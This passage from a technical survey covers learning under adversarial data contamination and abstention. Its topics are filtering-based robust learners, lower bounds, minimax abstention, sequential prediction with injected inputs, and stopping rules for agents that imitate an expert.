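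An intersection of k halfspaces depends on at most k directions. The 2017 algorithm approximates these directions from the degree-2 Chow parameters and solves the remaining k-dimensional problem by brute force. Its error grows like ν^(1/11). Ignoring all other factors, the error is 66% at ν = 1%, which is worse than guessing, and 43% at ν = 0.01%.

Goel and colleagues obtained an error of ε for noise of order ε, as a by-product of their tolerant testable learner. Suppose the learner's tolerance θ is set to ν. The learner accepts because the contaminated inputs differ from a clean sample in at most a fraction ν of the points. The true rule errs on at most ν of the contaminated data, so the learner's error there is at most ν + 2ν + ε. Returning to the clean data adds at most another ν, for a total of 4ν + ε. At ν = 1%, this is 4% + ε instead of 66%. The drawbacks are a much longer running time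 for small ε and the need for L2 sandwiching polynomials.

### One distant point can ruin a regression

For label noise alone, an approximating polynomial for f is enough. This is a polynomial p* whose average squared difference from f under P is small, and it doesn't have to stay above or below f anywhere. In 2005, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed that L1 regression with such polynomials suffices for agnostic learning. If p̂ is the fitted polynomial, the classifier's error with the best threshold is at most half the average of |y − p̂(x)| over the training examples. Flipping a label changes |y − p*(x)| by at most 2, so flipping a fraction ν of the labels adds at most ν to the bound on the error.

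If the adversary can also move inputs, a single example can spoil this. Let P be the standard normal distribution and let f be the sign of x. The best approximating polynomial of degree 3 is about 1.2x − 0.13x³, and its average distance from f is at most about 0.5. Suppose the adversary plants one example at x = 1,000 in a sample of a million. The polynomial's value there is about −130 million, which alone adds about 130 to the average distance. The regression will choose a different polynomial that fits the planted example better and the clean ones worse.

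### Iterative polynomial filtering

In 2025, Klivans and colleagues showed that filtering the inputs first solves this problem. Their method, iterative polynomial filtering, works like the later Chow filter but searches the whole input space at once for polynomials whose average absolute value is tiny on the reference sample and whose sum over the training inputs is too large. For bounded contamination, it cuts a region only if the region's share of the training inputs is at least twice its share of the reference sample. So, apart from a small sampling error, it removes no more clean inputs than planted ones.

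The learner doesn't know p*, and p* itself is not tiny on average, since it is close to +1 or −1 on most of P. But p*² − 1 is tiny. Because f² = 1,

p*² − 1 = (p* − f)(p* + f).

If the average squared difference between p* and f is γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of |p*² − 1| under P by 2√γ + γ. The filter therefore keeps the sum of p*² − 1 over the surviving training inputs small. The clean survivors contribute almost nothing to this sum, so the planted survivors cannot contribute much either, and p*² averages about 1 on them unless they are very few. An example where |p*(x)| is about 1 adds at most about 2 to the total of |y − p*(x)|, no more than a flipped label adds, so planted examples that survive the filter are about as harmful as label noise.

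The rest of the proof counts errors. Take again 10,000 examples, of which 500 are planted, and suppose the filter removes 300 of these. Leaving out the ε terms, the classifier can be wrong on three groups of examples:

- It makes at most 200 errors on the surviving data, as if 200 labels had been flipped.
- The filter has removed at most 300 clean examples, and the classifier may be wrong on all of them.
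- It may also be wrong on the 500 clean examples that the adversary replaced.

The total is 1,000, or 2ν, however many planted examples the filter catches, because each one it misses can cause one error and each one it catches can lead to the loss of one clean example. The error is therefore at most 2ν + ε, which is optimal for deterministic classifiers.

Ordinary approximating polynomials are enough because p* doesn't have to predict the labels of planted examples correctly. The proof already counts every planted survivor as an error, and there are at most νn of them, so p* only has to be of moderate size on them. A sandwich would also force p* to be close to f on the planted inputs, which is unnecessary.

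The weaker requirement matters most for classes that are hard to sandwich. Klivans and colleagues gave the first non-trivial algorithms for monotone functions under uniform bits and convex sets under a Gaussian, with running time d^Õ(√d/ε⁸). For intersections of k halfspaces, the exponent is about (log k)/ε⁸, compared with k⁶/ε⁴ for the 2024 method. The dependence on k is exponentially better, but the dependence on ε is worse because the proof needs γ to be of order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and further logarithms, the new exponent is smaller only for six or more halfspaces.

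### Randomised classifiers and an error of ν

The 2025 paper left open whether randomised classifiers could reach an error of ν + ε. In the construction with one heavy input, a classifier that predicts +1 on that input with probability 1/2 is wrong on only 5% of P under either rule. Blanc proved in April 2026 that ν + ε is possible in general if the learner knows P or has a clean unlabelled sample from it. Without that information, the optimal error is 3ν/2. When P has no heavy inputs, as with a Gaussian, a randomised classifier can be rounded to a deterministic one with similar error, so heavy inputs are the only obstacle for deterministic classifiers.

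Blanc's argument assigns each candidate c in C an estimate of what fraction of the training set an adversary would have had to change if c were the true rule. The estimate counts both labels that contradict c and inputs that are too common compared with clean data. Some randomised classifier disagrees with each c on a share of P that is at most about the estimate for c. For the true rule, the estimate is at most about ν, so the classifier's error is too. But the proof gives no efficient way to find this classifier, even with an ERM subroutine.

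Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) found such an algorithm in September, in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. In each round, the algorithm forms a classifier by majority vote over a weighted mixture of candidates. It then calls ERM once to find a candidate whose disagreement with the votes so far is large compared with the corruption it would imply, and gives that candidate more weight. To make a prediction, the learner uses the classifier from a randomly chosen round. The number of rounds is of order 1/ε⁴, or about 8 × 10¹³ at ε = 10% with the paper's constants.

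A second version replaces the candidates with polynomials and needs no ERM. It filters the training data again in every round, with weights adapted to that round's polynomial. It can filter repeatedly because the total number of clean examples removed is at most the number of planted ones, apart from a small initial loss. An earlier draft needed sandwiching polynomials. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that ordinary approximating polynomials are enough.

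The table compares the results for intersections of k halfspaces under a Gaussian.

| Algorithm | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017 | About ν^(1/11) | Polynomial in d for fixed k |
| Goel and colleagues, 2024 | 4ν + ε | d^Õ(k⁶/ε⁴) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2025 | 2ν + ε | d^Õ(log k/ε⁸) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2026 | ν + ε, randomised | d^Õ(log k/ε²) |

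Agnostic learning needs a polynomial whose average absolute difference from f is small, but the average squared difference need not be small. In the 2026 paper, Klivans and colleagues proved that this condition is also enough under contamination if P is Gaussian or uniform over bit strings, although the degree rises from ℓ to order ℓ²/ε⁴. For bit strings, the proof uses a bound that OpenAI published in 2026.

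### When most of the training data is planted

Bounded contamination gives no useful guarantee once ν reaches 1/2. The 2025 paper therefore introduced heavy additive contamination, in which the adversary cannot remove examples but can add them until the training set is K times its original size. With K = 3, the adversary can plant two thirds of the data. Klivans and colleagues compare the task to PQ learning, because the learner has to find a usable part of the data instead of judging the whole set.

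The error guarantee depends on opt, the lowest error rate of any classifier in C on the full training set, including planted examples. The learner must achieve an error of at most K·opt + ε on clean data. Suppose there are 1,000 clean and 2,000 planted examples, and the best classifier errs on 30 of the 3,000. Then opt is 1%, K is 3, and K·opt is 3%, which is the error rate on the clean examples if all 30 errors fall on them. The learner can't rule this out, because the training set doesn't mark which examples are clean. For any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of K·opt.

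ERM meets this guarantee if there are enough clean examples for the VC dimension of C, since a classifier with 30 errors overall has at most 30 on the clean part. An efficient algorithm again has to filter and fit a polynomial, but ordinary approximating polynomials are no longer enough. Counting every planted example that survived the filter as an error was acceptable when there were few. With K = 3 there may be twice as many planted examples as clean ones, so the polynomial must stay close to the best classifier on the planted examples too.

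The classifier lies everywhere between two sandwiching polynomials, p_down and p_up. Their gap p_up − p_down is never negative and has a small average under P, so the filter can keep its sum over the surviving inputs small. This makes p_down close to the classifier on those inputs, planted or not. The filter also has to be more selective, cutting a region only if the planted examples there outnumber the clean ones by a factor of order K/ε. For K = 3 and ε = 10%, the paper's setting allows at most about one clean example in every 60 removed. The average gap must be of order ε²/K, and for intersections of k halfspaces the running time is d^Õ(K²k⁶/ε⁴).

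### An exponential lower bound for monotone functions

The stronger requirement for heavy contamination cannot simply be dropped, as the example of monotone functions shows. On uniformly random bits, these functions have approximating polynomials of degree about √d for constant ε, so a learner can handle bounded contamination in time 2^Õ(√d). But Klivans and colleagues proved that learning them under heavy contamination requires 2^Ω(d) examples, even for K = 2 and ε = 1/4.

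In their construction, the true rule is constant, either always +1 or always −1. The adversary takes m clean examples, draws another m uniformly random strings and gives these new strings the opposite label. The learner sees 2m random strings, half with each label, and the data have the same distribution under both rules. The learner can therefore do no better than guess, so with probability at least 1/2 its error is at least 1/2.

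If m is at most 2^(d/10)/10, the sample probably contains no two comparable strings. Some monotone function then fits all 2m labels, so opt is 0 and the learner should have an error of at most 1/4. For d = 200, even about 105,000 clean examples are too few. In the bounded model, the same data would correspond to ν = 1/2, so the guarantee of 2ν + ε would allow any error.

The attack works because the monotone function that fits the whole training set is very different from the true rule. It would fail if the adversary had to label the added examples correctly. Klivans and colleagues leave open the question of when efficient learning is possible in that case, since for many classes the known algorithms depend on the distribution of the inputs even when every label is correct.

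## Abstaining at a fixed price, and abstaining in a sequence

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately, without weighing one against the other. In Chow's 1957 model of abstention, an error carries a penalty of 1, an abstention carries a fixed penalty α below 1, and the learner tries to minimise the average penalty per test point, called the loss. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) applies this model to arbitrary covariate shift ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution").

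### Minimising the worst case

Like Rejectron, the learner runs ERM on the training data to get a classifier h. For any set of test points to abstain on, it can compute the largest loss possible under any true rule consistent with the training labels. It abstains on the set that makes this worst-case loss smallest. The calculation needs only h, the training data and the unlabelled test points.

Suppose again that the classifiers are intervals on a line, with 10,000 training examples, all labelled 0, and 10,000 test points. ERM returns the classifier that predicts 0 everywhere. Five of the gaps between training points hold 300 test points each, and the other test points are thinly spread. The true interval lies within a single gap, so predicting 0 everywhere risks a loss of 3%. Abstaining on all five gaps removes this risk but adds a loss of 0.15α. That is 1.5% at α = 0.1, so the learner abstains,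 but 4.5% at α = 0.3, so it predicts 0 instead. Rejectron with ε = 1% would reject all five gaps for either value of α.

With n training examples, n test points and VC dimension d, the expected loss is at most

α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

For d = 2, n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and a total variation distance of 0.2, this is 2% + 0.6% = 2.6%.

The proof is easiest to follow when an adversary replaces a fraction γ of n honest test points. A learner who knew which points were replaced could abstain on only those, for a loss of αγ. On the honest points, ordinary learning theory limits how often any consistent classifier disagrees with h. The minimax choice has a worst-case loss no higher than this option's, and the worst case covers the true rule. The learner therefore gets the same guarantee as if it knew which points were replaced.

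When P equals Q, only the second term remains, and it falls like d/n, compared with √(d/n) in PQ learning. The lower bound for PQ learning doesn't apply because rejections on P don't count toward the loss. In the construction behind that bound, with d = 2 and n = 10,000, the total variation distance is 99.5%, so the new guarantee still holds if the learner abstains on nearly all of Q, for a loss of about α. Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantee implies PQ bounds similar to Rejectron's, but the reverse does not hold.

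Total variation distance can again be too pessimistic. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1/2], the distance is 1/2, but h can err at most twice as often on Q as on P. If h has an error of 1% on P, never abstaining gives a loss of at most 2% on Q, while the formula gives a bound of α/2 + 1%, which is larger whenever α exceeds 2%. A sharper version of the theorem covers such cases without requiring the learner to be told that it is in one.

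To make the optimisation tractable, the learner may abstain on each point with some probability. The problem is then convex, and the learner solves it by repeatedly finding the worst consistent classifier. As in Rejectron, finding each classifier takes one ERM call on relabelled test points, and it is just as hard for halfspaces. For linear regression, however, Kalai and Kanade found a fully polynomial algorithm. It finds the linear function that differs most from h on the test data by optimising a quadratic function over the intersection of two ellipsoids, a problem for which efficient methods already existed.

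### Comparing likelihoods of right and wrong predictions

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) bases its selectors on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Let p_c be the density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. If the user knew both densities, the lemma would give the optimal selector, which accepts x when p_c(x)/p_w(x) exceeds a threshold. Among all selectors that reject the same share of correctly classified inputs, this one accepts the fewest misclassified inputs.

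Both densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate their ratio from labelled training data. One of their scores compares x's distances to its nearest neighbours among the training examples the classifier got right with its distances to its nearest neighbours among those it got wrong. They also combine this score with an existing one, the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs.

The scores were tested on CLIP, which matches images with text, on the image classifier EVA, and on a language model that rates Amazon reviews. The image tests mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with shifted versions such as sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. The table gives the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates.

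| Score | CLIP, 7 test sets | EVA, 4 test sets | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 8.43% | 5.43% | 13.9% |
| Gap between two highest outputs | 5.67% | 4.11% | 14.1% |
| Distance to all training data | 9.83% | 5.56% | 21.3% |
| Distances to right and wrong examples | 5.89% | 4.31% | 14.2% |
| Last score combined with the gap | 5.01% | 4.00% | 13.8% |

Separating right from wrong examples improves the distance score considerably. The combination beats the simple gap by a smaller margin. On reviews, even the best variant, at 13.6%, hardly improves on the highest class probability.

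The optimality results depend on assumptions that the worst-case theorems avoid. The highest predicted probability is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being right, but for neural networks it often doesn't. A variant based on class averages requires Gaussian features, and the nearest-neighbour score is optimal only in the limit of infinite data. The method also needs misclassified training examples, and ERM with realizable labels produces none. Most importantly, mistakes on the test data must resemble those on the training data. This selector therefore fails on repeated errors, as does any other selector fixed in advance.

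### Why a learner that must never be wrong abstains too often

The minimax rule needs the whole test set in advance. When inputs arrive one at a time, the learner must predict or abstain on each before it sees the next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a strict version in which an adversary chooses every input. The learner may answer "I don't know" and then gets the correct label, but it must make no mistakes. If C is finite, the learner can abstain whenever the remaining classifiers disagree. The label it then receives rules out at least one of them, so it abstains at most |C| − 1 times.

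That limit is too large to be useful for large classes, and it is tight even for intervals that start at 0. Suppose the inputs are the integers from 0 to 1,048,575, and the true rule labels everything up to some unknown a as 1. The adversary first presents 1,048,575. Only one classifier labels it 1, but the learner can't exclude that classifier, so it abstains and learns that the label is 0. The adversary then presents 1,048,574 and continues down to 1, forcing 1,048,575 abstentions. With real-valued endpoints, there is no limit on the number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) that allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions to about √(2|C|), or 1,448 in this example.

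If the inputs are independent draws from P, intervals that start at 0 become easy, because new inputs rarely fall between the largest example labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0. Intervals with two free endpoints remain hard, because a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every unseen input while all labels are 0. A learner that predicts 0 between two neighbouring 0s makes at most one mistake, which reveals where the interval is.

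### Injected points

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model between these extremes. In each of T rounds, the adversary either lets through a fresh draw from P or injects an input of its choice. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the correct label, but is never told which inputs were injected. Mistakes count in every round, while abstentions count only on clean inputs. With a fixed price per abstention, an adversary that injected half the inputs could force a total loss proportional to T, whereas in this model the learner can abstain on all the injected inputs without penalty.

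A similar choice arises in processors, which can either guess which branch a program will take and start executing it early, or wait. A wrong guess wastes work and waiting loses the speed-up, but the correct branch becomes known either way. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its motivating example.

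They also give the best algorithm for a learner that knows P. A set of classifiers V shatters some points if it can label them in every possible way. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from P, with ρ₀ = 1 for any nonempty V. The algorithm measures its remaining uncertainty by

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈ·ρ_d(V),

where β sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. It starts with V = C and handles each input x as follows:

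1. Split V into V₀ and V₁, the classifiers that label x as 0 and as 1.
2. If Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) both exceed ¾·Θ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise predict the label whose part has the larger Θ.
4. After a mistake, keep only the classifiers that label x correctly.

For thresholds on a line, Θ(V) is 1 + βr, where r is the probability of the region in which the remaining thresholds disagree. The learner always predicts while r is at least 1/β. Once r is below 1/(3β), it abstains on every input in the region. An adversary can keep injecting inputs in this region, but clean inputs rarely fall there.

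Every mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, there are at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. To bound the abstentions, suppose V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k points. Then V shatters those points together with x, so Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) exceeds Θ(V) by at most the sum over k of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x and k fresh draws. When x is drawn from P, that probability averages ρ_{k+1}(V), and the sum averages at most Θ(V)/β. An abstention requires the sum to exceed Θ(V)/2, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most 2/β.

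Setting β = T gives at most two expected clean abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions (d = 101) and a million rounds, the learner makes at most about 4,850 mistakes. The 2023 algorithm, which tracked one ρ_k at a time, had bounds of about 141,000 mistakes (d²·ln T) and 606 clean abstentions (6d). Neither algorithm is practical, because both need exact values of the shattering probabilities. The number of samples needed to estimate these in the obvious way grows like T to a power of order d.

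### When the learner doesn't know P

Without P, the learner must rely on its past inputs, which the adversary can distort. Suppose the learner estimates its uncertainty as the share of past examples whose label does not follow from the other examples. The adversary can inject many copies of one example, which pushes this share towards zero without teaching the learner anything.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, even at VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any learner that doesn't know P to make at least on the order of √T errors, counting both mistakes and abstentions on clean rounds. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from the root and 0 to all others. For T = 1,000,000, the adversary divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and moves one step down a hidden path with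 each block. The inputs in a block are random draws from 1,000 children of the current node, only one of which has label 1. One block, picked at random, is clean and the rest are injected, but the learner can't tell which is which. If the learner always abstains, it abstains on all 1,000 clean rounds. If it predicts 0 in each block until the positive child appears, it makes about 630 mistakes.

For a long time, matching algorithms existed only for special classes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee, of order T^(3/4), for every class of finite VC dimension against an "oblivious" adversary, who fixes all injections in advance. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for such adversaries. The table omits all constants, and also omits logarithms in the fourth and fifth rows.

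| P | Class | Mistakes | Clean abstentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any | d²·log T | d | Goel, Hanneke and colleagues |
| Known | Any | d·log T | 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | √(T·log T) | √(T·log T) | Goel, Hanneke and colleagues |
| Unknown | Halfspaces in the plane | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown, oblivious adversary | Any | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
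| Unknown, oblivious adversary | Any | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

The newest algorithm replaces probabilities with counts. It adds up β^(size) over every set of past examples that could have any combination of labels, given the labels of the remaining examples. Because it does not divide by the number of past examples, injected copies cannot dilute the sum. The rule for abstaining is the same as before. A mistake cuts the sum by a quarter, and any other round raises it by at most a factor of 1 + β, so the number of mistakes is of order βT.

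In any history, at most about d/β examples would have made the learner abstain had they come last. The clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the i-th one is among these examples with probability of order d/(βi). Summing over i gives on the order of (d/β)·log T abstentions on clean inputs, and giving older examples more weight removes the logarithm. With β = √(d/T), both kinds of error are of order √(dT). Changing β lowers one and raises the other, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve a better tradeoff in general.

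Similar rates hold for halfspaces and other classes with extra structure when the adversary adapts to the learner's behaviour. Yu and Blanchard leave the general case open. Little is known about noisy labels. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles thresholds with randomly flipped labels when P is known, and corrects some of the 2023 arguments for unknown P.

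### When an agent should stop

An agent's choices also affect which inputs it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* studies agents that imitate an expert. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in a test environment, where the same action may have different consequences. For example, a self-driving car might learn from instrumented vehicles in one city and dashcam footage in another. The learner outputs a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

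SeqRejectron, the paper's algorithm, first picks a policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It then selects a few other matching policies as validators. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The expert's policy also matches the recorded actions, so it is enough for one validator to disagree before the agent first departs from that policy.

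A symmetry argument shows why a small number of validators is enough. Suppose an opponent draws a matching policy at random from a known distribution, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. On any run, each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent, so the opponent's policy is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem, some way of drawing validators then gives about the same guarantee against every matching policy, including the expert's.

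With N candidate policies and n runs from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the test are both of order √(log N/n), up to logarithmic factors. The extra cost is measured as a share of the largest possible cost of a run. With a million policies, ten million runs and 95% confidence, the explicit bound is 4.6%, and it does not depend on the length of a run. According to the paper's analysis, applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of runs needed by the square of the length.

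If policies choose actions at random, a single disagreement means little. The agent instead adds up the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between its own action probabilities and each validator's. It stops when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold. For example, if the agent assigns two actions probabilities of 50% each and a validator assigns them 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.005, so the total exceeds a threshold of 0.1 at the 20th step.

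The experiments used an approximate version of the algorithm and 30 expert demonstrations per environment. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the performance gap this closed between the unaided agent and the expert.

| Task | Change in the test | Gap recovered | Training runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
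| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Selecting validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum, where randomly chosen ones left 27% of the gap instead of 0.2%. Elsewhere the difference was within the noise. It mattered more that validators could disagree with the agent in unfamiliar states. For the walker, validators trained without the test runs recovered only 16%. In Space Invaders, counting how often the most likely actions differed recovered 4%, compared with 68% for the Hellinger budget at the same limit on stopping.

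The method helps little when a shift does not lead the agent to unfamiliar states. When the walker was shoved once at the start, its later states resembled those in training, and stopping did not help. The method also requires recordings of the expert in the test environment, which may not exist before deployment. Under a large shift, the agent may stop in nearly every run.
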